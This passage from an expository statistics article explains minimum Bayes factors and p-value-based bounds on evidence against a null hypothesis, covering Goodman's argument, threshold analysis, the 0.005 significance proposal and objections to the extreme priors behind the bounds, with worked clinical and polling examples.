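As d increases, the centred normal bound changes slowly and tends to 1/3.87. The bound over all priors soon becomes useless, because it uses a prior concentrated on the observed effect in each of the ten age groups, which fits the noise in all ten estimates. When H0 is true and d = 10, T has a median of 9.34, so a typical result gives a maximum Bayes factor of exp(4.67), or more than 100 to 1, against a true null, while the centred normal bound is 1.

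Berger and Sellke foresaw this problem and suggested priors that treat all directions alike, so that a given total effect is equally likely to be spread over the age groups in any way. Under these priors, only the length of the vector of effects matters. The prior that gives the smallest Bayes factor fixes that length. For T = 18.31, a numerical search puts the length at about 3 standard errors and the Bayes factor at about 1/3.5. Nearly all of the gap between 1/3.1 and 1/9,450 therefore comes from choosing the prior's direction after seeing the data. Dropping the assumption of normality while keeping the symmetry makes little difference. Berger and Sellke also proposed using the density of T alone, which gives the same 1/3.5 because the distribution of T depends only on the length.

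In the row for two parameters, the centred normal bound is exactly −e·p·ln p, because a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom has an exponential distribution and so p = exp(−T/2). Under H1 the p-value then has the density ξ × p^(ξ − 1) with ξ = 1/(1 + v), which is the family assumed earlier for convenience. With more than two parameters, a centred normal prior can give more evidence than −e·p·ln p allows, for instance 3.10 to 1 rather than 2.46 to 1 with ten parameters.

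Sellke nevertheless considers the p-value formula "plausible" for chi-squared tests, because his calculations also give v an exponential distribution. This is reasonable because, with many parameters, a normal prior with a known variance almost fixes the total size of the effects, and most investigators don't know that size so precisely in advance.

Small samples can be combined with several parameters. In a regression that tests d coefficients, with ν degrees of freedom left for estimating the error variance, the test uses an F-statistic. The best g-prior has 1 + g = F, and the minimum for F above 1 is

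minBF01 = F^(d/2) × [(d + ν)/(dF + ν)]^((d+ν)/2)

When d = 1, this is the t-test bound, and as ν grows it becomes the chi-squared bound with T = dF. For a test of three coefficients with ν = 9 and p = 0.05, F is 3.86 and the bound is 1/3.4, compared with 1/2.6 at the same p-value in a very large sample.

Choosing g after seeing the data also removes a defect of g-priors. Pericchi and Perez (2017), in *Converting P-Values in Adaptive Robust Lower Bounds of Posterior Probabilities*, point out that with g fixed, the Bayes factor can stay finite even when the likelihood ratio against H0 goes to infinity. For four observations and g = 4, the evidence against a zero mean can never exceed 11.2 to 1, even if all four are nearly identical and far from zero. This limit disappears when g can grow with F.

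### Making the bound respond to sample size

In a z-test, the minimum stays the same as n grows because the class contains ever narrower priors. One remedy is to exclude them, as Kline (2022) does in *Bayes Factors Based on p-Values and Sets of Priors With Restricted Strength* by taking the minimum only over priors that are not too strong. A prior's strength is the size of an imaginary sample that would carry the same information.

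In the earlier formula for normal priors with a free centre and a minimum width, if the prior may be worth at most M observations, v is at least n/M and the bound is √(1 + n/M) × exp(−z²/2). For M = 10 and z = 1.96, the bound is 0.49 with 100 observations and 1.47 with 1,000. With M fixed, it grows without limit as n increases, just as the Bayes factor does under a fixed prior. A Bayes factor of 1/10 is possible only if the p-value is about 0.008 or less when n is ten times M, and about 0.0024 or less when n is a hundred times M. Without the minimum width, a p-value of 0.032 is low enough. Kline concludes that the cutoff for statistical significance should be lowered further.

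Pericchi and Perez start from the p-value formula and multiply it by a correction for sample size. For one parameter, their "adaptive robust lower bound" is

−e × p × ln p × √(2πn / (e² × (z² + ln n)))

The correction is based on how quickly a significance threshold must fall as n grows for a result exactly at the threshold to keep roughly the same Bayes factor. In one example, a threshold of 0.05 at n = 10 falls to 0.0135 at n = 100, 0.0038 at n = 1,000 and 0.0011 at n = 10,000. The correction scales −e·p·ln p so that it tends to 1 along such a sequence of thresholds. For p = 0.05 and n = 50, the scaled value is 0.95, which gives H0 a posterior probability of 49% from even prior odds. The unit-information prior gives 52%.

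The agreement is good, but it also shows that "lower bound" is the wrong name, because the formula approximates the Bayes factor under a default prior and many other priors give smaller values. At p = 0.05, the best centred normal prior gives 0.47 whatever the sample size, so 0.95 is not the smallest value that a reasonable prior could give.

Two further proposals use intrinsic Bayes factors. They start from a flat prior over all possible effects, which has no finite total and so leaves the Bayes factor defined only up to an arbitrary constant. A training sample fixes the constant. An ordinary intrinsic Bayes factor averages over the possible training samples, whereas Clare (2024), in *A Universal Robust Bound for the Intrinsic Bayes Factor*, uses the imaginary training sample that makes the Bayes factor smallest.

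Clare proves that when H0 is true, −e·p·ln p divided by this new bound tends to zero as n grows. The p-value formula can never exceed 1, while the new bound increases without limit and so comes to favour the true null. Clare also postulates that the new bound is at least as large as −e·p·ln p at every sample size. This is not so for a normal mean. There, as *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* shows, the bound is

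√n × exp(−z²/2)

and at p = 0.05 it is below −e·p·ln p whenever n is 7 or less. With n = 1 it is simply the minimum over all priors.

The imaginary sample behind this formula is a single measurement exactly equal to the null value, and it turns the flat prior into the unit-information prior. The bound is slightly smaller than the unit-information Bayes factor because it keeps the flat prior and uses the imaginary measurement only to set its height, which equals the peak of the unit-information prior. A flat prior at that height is nowhere below the normal curve, so it gives H1 a higher marginal likelihood. For n = 50 and z = 1.96, the bound is 1.04 and the Bayes factor is the 1.09 given earlier. The usual approximation to the average over training samples gives 1.50.

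The formula is also a true lower bound for any prior g whose density never exceeds that height, because its marginal likelihood cannot exceed the one from the flat prior. In the blood-pressure trial, this means that no 1 mmHg range of effects has a probability above about 2% under H1. The bound is then 1.46, and a uniform prior from −25 to 25 mmHg almost reaches it. But a cardiologist who expects most drugs of this kind to change pressure by a few mmHg would give some 1 mmHg ranges a probability of 10% or more. The Bayes factor can then be as low as 0.47, so 1.46 is not a lower bound for such a prior.

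The method is also less reliable when the standard deviation is unknown. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors* applies it to a classic experiment in which ten patients took two sleeping drugs, with t = 4.06 and p = 0.0028, and obtains a bound of 0.012, or 1/82. Sellke's t-test formula gives a minimum of 1/27 for the same data, so the intrinsic bound, though designed to be more demanding, allows about three times as much evidence against H0. The two calculations treat the unknown standard deviation differently, with the intrinsic method using a different prior for it under each hypothesis.

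Bounds that depend on n also require the user to decide what n is. Sellke, citing Bradley Efron and Alan Gous, considers it an advantage of −e·p·ln p that it doesn't require a sample size, which can be ambiguous. For example, a trial might follow 10,000 patients of whom 200 die, and the precision of its estimated effect on mortality would depend mainly on the 200 deaths. The factor √n is 100 if n is the number of patients and about 14 if it is the number of deaths, so the bounds for the same p-value would differ about sevenfold.

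## The case for reporting the bound instead of choosing a prior

Attempts to make the bound depend on sample size bring back the kind of choice the bound avoids, such as a minimum width for the prior or a definition of n. Some statisticians would rather keep the simple formula and report its result as a limit on the evidence. Goodman (1999) made an influential case for this in *Toward Evidence-Based Medical Statistics*, a pair of articles for physicians.

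Goodman begins with a paper chosen because it was typical of medical research, a trial of hydrocortisone for chronic fatigue syndrome that gave p = 0.06. Its discussion section opened by stating that the treatment was associated with an improvement in symptoms. The investigators added only later that the improvement was small, that other outcomes had not changed, that no earlier study supported the finding and that the case for the biological mechanism was weak. They even advised against using the drug. Goodman thinks researchers treat the p-value as an error rate for their conclusion, which makes everything else they know about the drug seem secondary.

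### Goodman's argument

The argument for reporting the minimum Bayes factor has four premises:

1. Bayes' theorem separates what the data contribute (the Bayes factor) from what the reader believed beforehand (the prior odds). A research paper should supply the first and leave the second to its readers.
2. When the alternative is vague, the Bayes factor also depends on g, and readers disagree about g.
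3. The minimum Bayes factor does not require anyone to choose g.
4. If the strongest evidence the data could provide is too weak to convince a reader, a full Bayesian analysis will also find it too weak, whatever g it uses.

Goodman concludes that the minimum Bayes factor is "objective" and can replace the p-value as a measure of evidence.

The fourth premise is arithmetic, and it holds without exception for Goodman's formula, exp(−z²/2), because that formula covers every possible g. The third premise is a little too strong, because someone still has to choose the class of priors even if no one has to choose g. In the blood-pressure trial, that choice moves the bound from 1/6.8 to 1/2.1. Still, a paper can print the bounds for three or four standard classes, whereas it can't print a Bayes factor for every prior a reader might hold.

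### How much the prior's scale can matter

The second premise has recent support in Lovric's work on Bayes factors that change direction with the prior. One example is a clinical trial with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96. If single observations have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated effect is only 0.028. Normal priors centred on zero then give these results:

| Standard deviation of g | BF01 |
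|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.707 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 20.7 |

The largest value is 33 times the smallest. Lovric considers all four priors defensible, and 0.707 is the default scale in popular software.

Lovric thinks the reversals undermine Goodman's claim to objectivity. But the sentence Lovric quotes from Goodman is about the *minimum* Bayes factor, which does not change with the prior's scale. Analysts who would choose different rows of the table can still agree that the evidence against H0 is at most 2.1 to 1, so the reversals are a good reason to report the bound.

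The problem is worst for borderline results. With the blood-pressure trial's standard error of 2 mmHg, a result with z = 2.5 would favour H0 only if the prior's standard deviation exceeded 45 mmHg, and one with z = 3 only if it exceeded 180 mmHg. Nobody would choose such priors. In a very large trial, though, the standard error is so small that ordinary priors can reverse even strong results. With 5,000 observations, a result with z = 3 favours H0 once the prior standard deviation exceeds 1.27, and the widest prior in the table is above that.

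### Working backwards from a conclusion

Goodman applies the fourth premise through threshold analysis, which starts from a desired conclusion and works back to the prior it would need. Held and colleagues trace the method to Good, who proposed it more than 70 years ago. Good also applied it to imaginary data. If 20 correct guesses of random digits in a row would persuade you that extra-sensory perception probably exists, your prior odds in its favour must already be above 1 in 10²⁰.

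Suppose a reader wants the posterior probability of H0 to be no higher than t. Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives the highest prior odds that could allow this:

Pr(H0) / Pr(H1) ≤ [t/(1 − t)] / minBF01

In Goodman's example, a trial of a migraine remedy gives p = 0.09, for which the minimum Bayes factor is about 1/4. For the posterior probability of H0 to be as low as t = 5%, the prior odds of H0 can be at most (1/19) × 4 = 0.21, which is a prior probability of about 17%.

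Goodman then considers two opposite scenarios for the remedy. In one, existing medical knowledge makes a benefit likely, and a reader could reasonably put the prior probability of no effect below 17%. In the other, there is little reason to expect the remedy to work, and no reader could justify a prior that low. Investigators would conventionally report the result as "not significant" in both cases. With threshold analysis, they have to say which scenario they believe and defend it.

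The next table gives the highest starting probability of H0 that the data could lower to 5%, for any prior and for normal priors centred on the null value.

| p-value | Any prior | Centred normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 59% | 25% |
| 0.005 | 73% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 69% |

Only a reader who starts below the relevant figure can reach 5%, and only with a g close to the most favourable one. For the migraine remedy, a reader who starts at 15% could reach 5% with a prior concentrated near the observed effect, but could get no lower than about 7% with a centred normal prior.

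Goodman's other example is a finding about transfusion with p = 0.01, one of 50 outcomes tested. If all 50 null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.01 or less would be 39%. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by 50, giving 0.5, so the finding is no longer significant. Goodman instead leaves the bound at 0.036 and accounts for the number of outcomes in the prior probability. If the investigators expected one real effect among the 50 outcomes, each null hypothesis has a prior probability of 98%, and the posterior probability of this one is at least 64%. If they had a strong biological reason to expect an effect on this outcome, they could give its null hypothesis a much lower prior probability.

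This seems better than treating all 50 outcomes alike, but it works only if readers know there were 50. The bound would still be 0.036 in a paper that mentioned only one outcome.

Analysts can also work backwards to g itself. Held and colleagues describe a method called the Analysis of Credibility, which finds the normal prior, centred on zero, that is just sceptical enough to make a significant result unconvincing. If the 95% confidence interval runs from L to U, both on the same side of zero, 95% of this prior lies within

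(U − L)² / (4√(UL))

of zero. In a meta-analysis of corticosteroids for Covid-19, the RECOVERY trial contributed a log odds ratio with an interval from −0.82 to −0.25. The formula gives 0.18, which corresponds to odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.19. A sceptic who thinks these drugs are unlikely to cut the odds of death by more than about 16% can therefore still doubt the result. For the blood-pressure trial, L is zero and the limit is infinite, so any centred normal prior, however wide, is sceptical enough.

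This kind of reasoning is useful because it produces a prior that other people can compare with what they know. Some critics call it cheating because it lets people choose a prior to get the answer they want. That would be a fair complaint if no one made the comparison.

### Two stopping plans, one bound

Goodman also argues that the p-value depends on things unrelated to the evidence. For example, six patients each try treatments A and B. The first five do better on A and the sixth on B. If the treatments are equally good, each patient's result is like a coin toss.

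Two investigators treated the same six patients with the same treatments and saw the same outcomes, five preferences for A followed by one for B, but their p-values differ because they had different stopping plans. One planned from the start to study six patients. The probability of exactly one preference for B is then 6 × (1/2)⁶, and the only more extreme result, six preferences for A, has probability (1/2)⁶, so the one-sided p-value is 7/64, or 0.11. The other planned to stop at the first preference for B or after six patients, whichever came first. Under this plan the preference for B can only come last, so the factor of 6 disappears and the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03.

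The likelihood under either plan is a constant times θ⁵(1 − θ), where θ is the probability that a patient does better on A. The constant cancels when one likelihood is divided by another. The best-fitting value is θ = 5/6, so the minimum Bayes factor over all priors is

(1/2)⁶ / [(5/6)⁵ × (1/6)] = 0.23

for both investigators.

Bounds computed from the p-value alone don't have this advantage. Putting the two p-values into −e·p·ln p gives 0.66 and 0.29, so the investigators would disagree again. Anyone who wants the bound for this reason has to calculate it from the likelihood.

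Ignoring the stopping plan also makes false positives more common. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulates a study of a reading app that has no effect, in which a school district checks the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000. The district stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, and 37.6% of studies end in a false positive. In this test, p is below 0.05 exactly when the minimum Bayes factor is below 1/6.8, so a district that stopped at that value of the bound would get false positives just as often.

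If the null hypothesis is true and the prior is fixed in advance, the chance that the Bayes factor ever falls to 1/6.8 is at most 15%, however often the district checks the data. The bound, by contrast, would eventually pass any threshold if the district could keep checking indefinitely. Goodman seems right that identical data provide identical evidence, but that does not make it safe to use the bound to decide when to stop collecting data.

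### Tools based on the bound

Held's nomogram lets doctors use the bound without doing any calculation. It adapts a chart they already use to turn a diagnostic test result into the probability of a disease. Held's version has three scales: the prior probability of H0, the p-value and the lowest possible posterior probability of H0. A straight line through any two values gives the third. The p-value scale is based on the bound −e·p·ln p.

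Held applies the bound to a trial of CHART, a radiotherapy technique for lung cancer. Before the trial, 11 clinicians gave a 10% chance that it would offer no survival benefit. The trial found a 9-point improvement in two-year survival, with p = 0.003. The lowest posterior probability of "no benefit" is then 0.5% for someone who starts at 10%, 4.5% for someone who starts at 50% and 30% for someone who starts at 90%. Doctors can also read Held's graph backwards, from a posterior probability to a prior. For the posterior probability to be as low as the p-value, 0.3%, they must start at 6% or less.

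In *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) recommend that researchers planning a study report its power divided by its significance threshold. With power of 25% and a threshold of 0.05, this ratio is 5 to 1, which they say "hardly inspires confidence" in a significant result. Once the data are in, they recommend reporting the Bayes factor, or at least its upper limit, 1/(−e·p·ln p), which they call the Bayes factor bound.

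At p = 0.05 this limit is below 5 to 1, because the planning ratio covers all significant results and this one is only just significant. Bayarri and colleagues admit that the bound is biased against the null hypothesis, but they think it would still mislead readers less than a p-value on its own. They also give a frequentist justification for Bayes factors, which is that if H0 is true, the average Bayes factor against it among significant results equals the planning ratio. This equality requires a prior fixed in advance, so it does not extend to the bound.

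The pharmacologist David Colquhoun prefers to express the evidence as a false positive risk, the probability that a claimed effect is not real. In *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'*, Colquhoun (2019) divides the likelihood of the observed effect by the likelihood of no effect to get a ratio L. He then reports 1/(1 + L), which is the posterior probability of H0 when the prior odds are even. At p = 0.05, L is about 3 and the risk is about 25%. This L is close to the bound of 3.4 for symmetric priors rather than the bound of 6.8 for all priors, apparently because the calculation counts results in both directions.

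Colquhoun has also used threshold analysis, with a result close to Berger and Sellke's for symmetric priors. For the risk to be 5% at p = 0.05, an investigator must have been 87% sure beforehand that the effect was real, and Colquhoun doubts that a journal would accept a paper that admitted this. But Colquhoun now prefers to report L or the risk itself, partly because calculating the prior needed for a 5% risk could turn 5% into another rigid cutoff.

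Readers who think in terms of confidence intervals can use the intervals described earlier, which Pawel and colleagues call minimum support intervals. They contain every null value whose minimum Bayes factor is at least k. With the p-value formula, the interval for k = 1/10 is the 99.25% confidence interval. Researchers can calculate these intervals from a published estimate and its standard error.

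### The proposal to lower the threshold to 0.005

The bound's most public use has been in a dispute about statistical significance. In 2018 Daniel Benjamin, James Berger and many co-authors proposed that claims of new discoveries should require p < 0.005 instead of p < 0.05. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, they argued partly that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence on a Bayes factor scale. Under the p-value formula, the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is at most 2.5 to 1 at p = 0.05 and 14 to 1 at p = 0.005.

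This is a strong argument that 0.05 is a lenient standard for announcing a discovery. But the bound cannot show that 0.005 is strict enough, because 14 to 1 is also a maximum. After a result with p = 0.005, a sceptic who started at 10 to 1 in favour of H0 would still give H0 a probability of at least 42%. Someone who started at even odds could put it as low as 7%.

Daniël Lakens and colleagues objected on other grounds, arguing that researchers should justify a threshold for each study from the consequences of errors, the plausibility of the hypothesis and the sample size. Others objected to dividing results into two groups, which a new threshold would still do. Moving from 0.05 to 0.005 would also require about 70% more patients for a simple z-test with 80% power. The sceptic's 42% supports Lakens's argument, since the same p-value can be enough for one hypothesis and far too little for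 another.

None of this has changed practice much. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cites a study of biomedical papers from 1990 to 2015, in which 96% of the abstracts that reported p-values had at least one p-value of 0.05 or less. In an update to 2025, the share was between 94% and 98% in every year since 1998. In psychology, 96% of standard articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results are known.

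Official advice has also become more cautious about abandoning p-values. In 2021 a task force of the American Statistical Association said they are useful when researchers apply and interpret them properly. The 2026 review describes the Bayes factor bound as a way to make a p-value easier to interpret, but its workflow for researchers includes an effect size, an interval and an exact p-value, and omits the bound.

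### Does the bound only relabel the p-value?

In a z-test, the bound is a function of the p-value, so both rank studies in the same order. A journal that required a bound below 1/6.8 would accept the same results as one that required p < 0.05, so it is unclear what anyone gains by reporting the bound instead of the p-value.

Replacing significance thresholds with minimum Bayes factors can change little in brain imaging. Costa, Liloia and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimum Bayes Factor Based Threshold for Activation Likelihood Estimation*, study a technique that combines many experiments to find where in the brain their results converge. To replace its usual thresholds, they searched for equivalent minimum Bayes factors in six datasets of 19 to 109 experiments. The simplest threshold, p < 0.05, matched a maximum Bayes factor of about 4 in every dataset. A stricter one, which starts from p <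 0.001, matched 119, and the strictest matched values of roughly 100,000 to 240,000.

The agreement between datasets follows from the formula rather than from any property of brains. One-sided p-values of 0.05 and 0.001 correspond to z = 1.645 and z = 3.09, which make exp(z²/2) equal to 3.87 and 119. The stricter method discards small clusters of points, but the Bayes factor threshold works on one point at a time, so it left patches far from the regions that the original method had found. Removing these patches meant raising the threshold so far that, in the worst case, it also removed 94.5% of the points on which the methods agreed. The Bayes factor calculation is faster, however, taking seconds instead of minutes or hours.

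Goodman answers the relabelling objection by arguing that people reason differently with the two numbers. A p-value is a probability, so readers easily take it for the probability that the conclusion is wrong. A Bayes factor is a multiplier, so readers need prior odds before they can draw a conclusion from it, and to supply those they have to discuss the mechanism, the earlier studies and whatever else they know. The relabelling is also not exact outside simple cases, since two p-values correspond to one bound in the example of the six patients.

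This is a reasonable hope, but changing the units does not guarantee better reasoning. Costa and colleagues describe the Bayes factor as expressing how probable a real effect is at a given point in the brain, which is close to the mistake Goodman wanted to prevent. They also call 119 "strong" evidence, although it is the most that any alternative could give, and the maximum for a centred normal prior is 23. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* calls for controlled studies of whether other ways of rewording p-values reduce misinterpretation, and the bound needs the same kind of test.

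### When the actual Bayes factor is far from the bound

A more serious objection, which Berger and Sellke concede, is that the bound limits the evidence in only one direction. A bound near 1 shows that the evidence against H0 is weak, but a small bound does not show that it is strong, because the Bayes factor for a reader's own prior may be much larger.

The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox is one cause, as the reading-app example in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* shows. In one trial, with 100 pupils per group, the app raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations. In another, with 10,000 per group, it raises them by 0.03. Both have p = 0.034, so the p-value formula gives both the same bound of at most 3.2 to 1 against "no effect". With a normal prior of standard deviation 0.5, the smaller trial gives 2.2 to 1 against "no effect", which is fairly close to the bound, but the larger one gives 3.7 to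 1 *in favour* of "no effect".

The same thing can happen with stronger results. In the analysis of RECOVERY by Pawel and colleagues, "no effect" lies outside the minimum support interval for k = 1/10, so some centred normal prior gives a Bayes factor of more than 10 to 1 against it. With their own, much wider normal prior, "no effect" lies inside the support interval for k = 1/10, so the Bayes factor against it is no more than 10 to 1.

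An empirical Bayes factor partly answers the objection by estimating the evidence instead of bounding it. It replaces g with the posterior distribution obtained from a flat prior, which for a normal estimate is centred on z with variance 1. The density of z under H1 is then 1/√(4π), so the Bayes factor for H0 over H1 is √2 × exp(−z²/2).

This calculation uses the data twice, first to build the prior and then to test it, which flatters H1. A fairer test would use a second trial of the same size. The two z-values would differ by sampling error with variance 2, and this would lower the logarithm of the density under H1 by 1/2 on average. Correcting for it gives

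BF01 = √(2e) × exp(−z²/2) ≈ 2.33 × exp(−z²/2)

For the blood-pressure trial, the result is 0.34, or 1/2.9. Unlike the bound, this Bayes factor can favour the null hypothesis, and it does whenever z is below 1.30 (p above 0.19).

But it can never favour H0 by more than 2.33 to 1, even if a huge trial finds no effect at all. It also depends only on z, so it gives about 4 to 1 against H0 in both reading-app trials, including the one where the fixed prior favoured H0. An investigator who wants to show strong evidence that a treatment does nothing still has to choose a prior.

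## The objection that the bound rests on an extreme prior

A minimum Bayes factor is the ordinary Bayes factor for one particular prior, which the search over the class reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. The objection is that nobody holds that prior. It depends on the result, so nobody could have specified it before the study, and it is unclear why a paper should report a number that describes no reader's evidence.

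### The prior behind each bound

Suppose that single outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and that a study gives z = 1.96. With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.196. With 10,000 observations, they are 0.01 and 0.0196. These are the priors that give the minimum in each class:

| Class | Implied prior, n = 100 | Implied prior, n = 10,000 | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
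| All priors | certainty that the effect is 0.196 | certainty that the effect is 0.0196 | 1/6.8 |
| Symmetric | half on 0.196, half on −0.196 | half on 0.0196, half on −0.0196 | 1/3.4 |
| Single-peaked | uniform from −0.28 to 0.28 | uniform from −0.028 to 0.028 | 1/2.4 |
| Centred normal | standard deviation 0.17 | standard deviation 0.017 | 1/2.1 |

To hold the prior in the top row, someone would have to know in advance that the effect, if there was one, would exactly equal the estimate. The symmetric prior requires knowing the effect's size but not its direction. The centred normal prior looks much more ordinary, but its standard deviation is √(z² − 1) standard errors, so it also comes from the data.

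The same p-value therefore implies a different belief about effect sizes in each study. The normal prior for 100 observations gives a 77% chance that the effect is larger than 0.05 in either direction, while the prior for 10,000 observations gives a 0.3% chance. If both studies tested the same treatment, nobody could consistently hold both priors.

This causes an error if a reader multiplies the two bounds. Over all priors, each study gives at most 6.8 to 1 against H0, and the product is 47 to 1. But the small study reaches 6.8 to 1 only if the effect is 0.196, and the large one only if it is 0.0196. The single effect that best fits both studies is 0.021, which gives 10 to 1, the most the combined data can give under any prior.

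### Published versions of the objection

Pratt, in the 1987 reply to Berger and Sellke, asks whether the minimising priors are "palatable". Pratt calls the prior on a single point "clearly an exaggeration" and considers the prior on a symmetric pair of points somewhat better for a two-sided test but worse for a one-sided test. All these priors depend on the data, which Pratt expects most people who care about priors to dislike. People's actual priors will often be far from the minimising ones, so their posterior probabilities of H0 may be far above the lower bounds. Pratt still agrees with Berger and Sellke's main conclusion and thinks this gap strengthens it.

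In *Understanding Bayes*, a series of blog tutorials for psychologists, Etz calls the single-point prior an "oracle prior", the one you would choose if you could see the result ahead of time, and says that using it in an analysis is cheating. Etz considers choosing the best width for a centred normal prior a subtler way to cheat. Etz still uses the bounds from both priors as benchmarks, because they help to explain why so many results with p < 0.05 have weak Bayes factors.

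The objection also comes up outside statistics. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) applies Bayes factors to political case studies, where the data are documents and interviews. In its example, nine of twelve pieces of evidence favour the researcher's explanation. The researcher claims that more than half of all the evidence anyone could collect would favour it, and wants to represent this claim by a share of 9/12, which fits the data best. A critic objects that the researcher picked that share after seeing the counts. The researcher instead commits in advance to an average over every share above one half. The Bayes factor against a share of exactly one half is 4.8 to 1 for the researcher's first choice and 2.7 to 1 for the average.

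Some well-known criticisms of these Bayes factors are about the prior probability placed on the null hypothesis, not about whether the prior under the alternative is too favourable to H1. Greenland and Poole (2013) object to giving a single parameter value a lump of prior probability, which they interpret as a bet that someone already has decisive proof of the null. Casella and Berger (Roger Berger, not the James Berger who wrote with Sellke) argue in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987) that a lump of one half is biased in favour of H0. Stephen Vardeman, in a comment on both 1987 articles, calls the lump "completely unappealing".

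Andrew Gelman criticises both parts of the usual prior in *From my new article in the journal Epidemiology* (2013). True effects in fields such as epidemiology and political science are typically not zero, which counts against the lump of probability at zero. They are also bounded, which counts against the very wide distribution that often goes with it. His second criticism, that default priors tend to be too wide, is almost the reverse of the objection to minimum Bayes factors, which is that the implied prior can be far too narrow in a large study.

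### How extreme is the implied prior?

Nobody could defend the single-point prior as an actual opinion, but the centred normal prior is more plausible. Because its relative variance satisfies 1 + v = z², the observed z-value is always exactly one standard deviation from zero under H1. Someone with this prior would therefore have believed that a result at least this extreme had a 32% probability if H1 was true, whatever the z-value and the sample size, and that belief isn't absurd.

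A prior that narrows as the study grows can be reasonable, because investigators who expect small effects plan large studies. If they plan for 80% power at the 0.05 level, the effect they expect is 2.8 standard errors, whether the study has 100 participants or 10,000. The scaling therefore suits investigators who chose the sample size to match the effect they expected, but not those who analysed 10,000 records because that was how many a hospital had.

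An example from C. N. Morris, another of the 1987 commentators, lets us compare the implied prior with a realistic one. A candidate belongs to a party whose candidates have always received between 40% and 60% of the vote. Three polls have nearly the same p-value, with support from 15 of 20 voters, 115 of 200, and 1,046 of 2,000. Morris asks which poll should encourage the candidate most. For our comparison, we take exactly even support as the null hypothesis, although this is rather artificial for an election. As the realistic prior, we can use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which puts about 95% of candidates between 40% and 60%.

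| Poll | Implied standard deviation | Centred normal bound | BF01 with the realistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 20 points | 1/2.3 | 1/1.3 |
| 115 of 200 | 6 points | 1/2.4 | 1/2.3 |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 2 points | 1/2.3 | 1/1.6 |

For the poll of 200, the implied prior is close to what a well-informed reader would believe. It is four times as wide as it should be for the poll of 20, and less than half as wide for the poll of 2,000. Even so, the realistic Bayes factor is within a factor of two of the bound for all three polls.

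So the strangeness of a prior is a poor guide to how wrong the resulting answer is. Greenland and Poole find the same with confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a 95% posterior interval under a flat prior. For a cancer drug, that prior makes it equally credible that the drug multiplies the death rate by 1,000, divides it by 1,000 or leaves it unchanged. People use confidence intervals even though nobody believes this.

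They also show that half the two-sided p-value is approximately a lower bound on the posterior probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. The bound holds for symmetric, single-peaked priors centred on zero with no lump of probability at zero, and the flat prior reaches it. In one of their examples, the bound is 1.4%. Normal priors with standard deviations of four, two and one standard errors give 1.7%, 2.5% and 6%. The flat prior, though absurd, therefore gives a good approximation for readers whose own priors are fairly wide, but a bad one for sceptics who expect small effects.

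### How biased an analysis must be to match the p-value

Berger and Sellke reply that if the minimising prior is too favourable to the alternative, an analysis whose posterior probability for H0 is as low as the p-value must be even more favourable to it.

At p = 0.05, H0 has to start at a probability of 15% to end at 5%, even under the symmetric prior most favourable to the alternative. That prior puts the other 85% on two points, half at the estimate and half at its mirror image. The reader would need to have doubted H0 before the study and known the size of the effect.

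For smaller p-values, the prior must be even more biased against H0. With the same kind of two-point prior, H0 must start at 12% for its posterior probability to be 1% at p = 0.01, and at 10% for it to be 0.1% at p = 0.001.

These figures are the most favourable to the alternative, because g is chosen from the data. If a reader of the study with 10,000 observations and z = 1.96 had chosen a centred normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 before seeing the data, the Bayes factor would be 2.9 in favour of H0. This reader would need a prior probability of 1.8% for H0 to reach a posterior probability of 5%.

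Berger and Sellke think that a starting probability below one half is rarely justifiable in a scientific report. They ask who would be convinced by an author who gave H0 a prior probability of 10%, found a posterior probability of 5% and rejected it. This seems right for a surprising claim. But David Hinkley, also commenting in 1987, points out that in many situations people already think the null hypothesis is false. If two earlier trials of similar drugs had worked, 15% might be a sensible starting probability for H0. The two points are much harder to defend, since even a reader who was confident that the drug worked would not have known that its effect was 3.9 mmHg in one direction or the other.

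### Why the objection matters for strong evidence but not for weak

The usual reply is that the extreme prior is used only to find a limit and isn't recommended as a prior. As in Goodman's argument, if the evidence for the alternative is weak even under an unrealistically favourable prior, it is weaker under realistic ones. This is why Pratt could dislike the minimising priors and still say that they helped Berger and Sellke's argument.

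An extreme assumption is harmless if it favours the conclusion you are arguing against. López and colleagues use the same reasoning to support a positive claim. Their "worst-case" Bayes factor assumes a share of exactly one half for the rival explanation, because that fits nine out of twelve better than any other share the rival allows. They pick it after seeing the data, just as the researcher wanted to pick 9/12, but their choice favours the rival explanation. The resulting 2.7 to 1 is therefore a lower limit on the evidence for the researcher's explanation, given the average that both sides accepted.

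The usual reply to this objection fails if a reader takes a small bound as proof of strong evidence. The next table compares the centred normal bound with the Bayes factor under the normal prior with standard deviation 0.2.

| p-value | Bound | BF01, n = 100 | BF01, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1/2.1 | 1/2.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.001 | 1/41 | 1/34 | 1/11 |

At p = 0.05, the evidence against H0 is weak in both studies. At p = 0.001, the figure of 41 to 1 is about right for the small study but overstates the evidence in the large one nearly fourfold.

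The bound over all priors does worse. At p = 0.001 it is 1/224, and a reader who starts at even odds and treats this number as the Bayes factor will give H0 a probability of 0.4%, whereas the fixed prior with 10,000 observations gives 8%. The objection is fully justified here, because using 1/224 this way amounts to claiming to have known the exact effect in advance.

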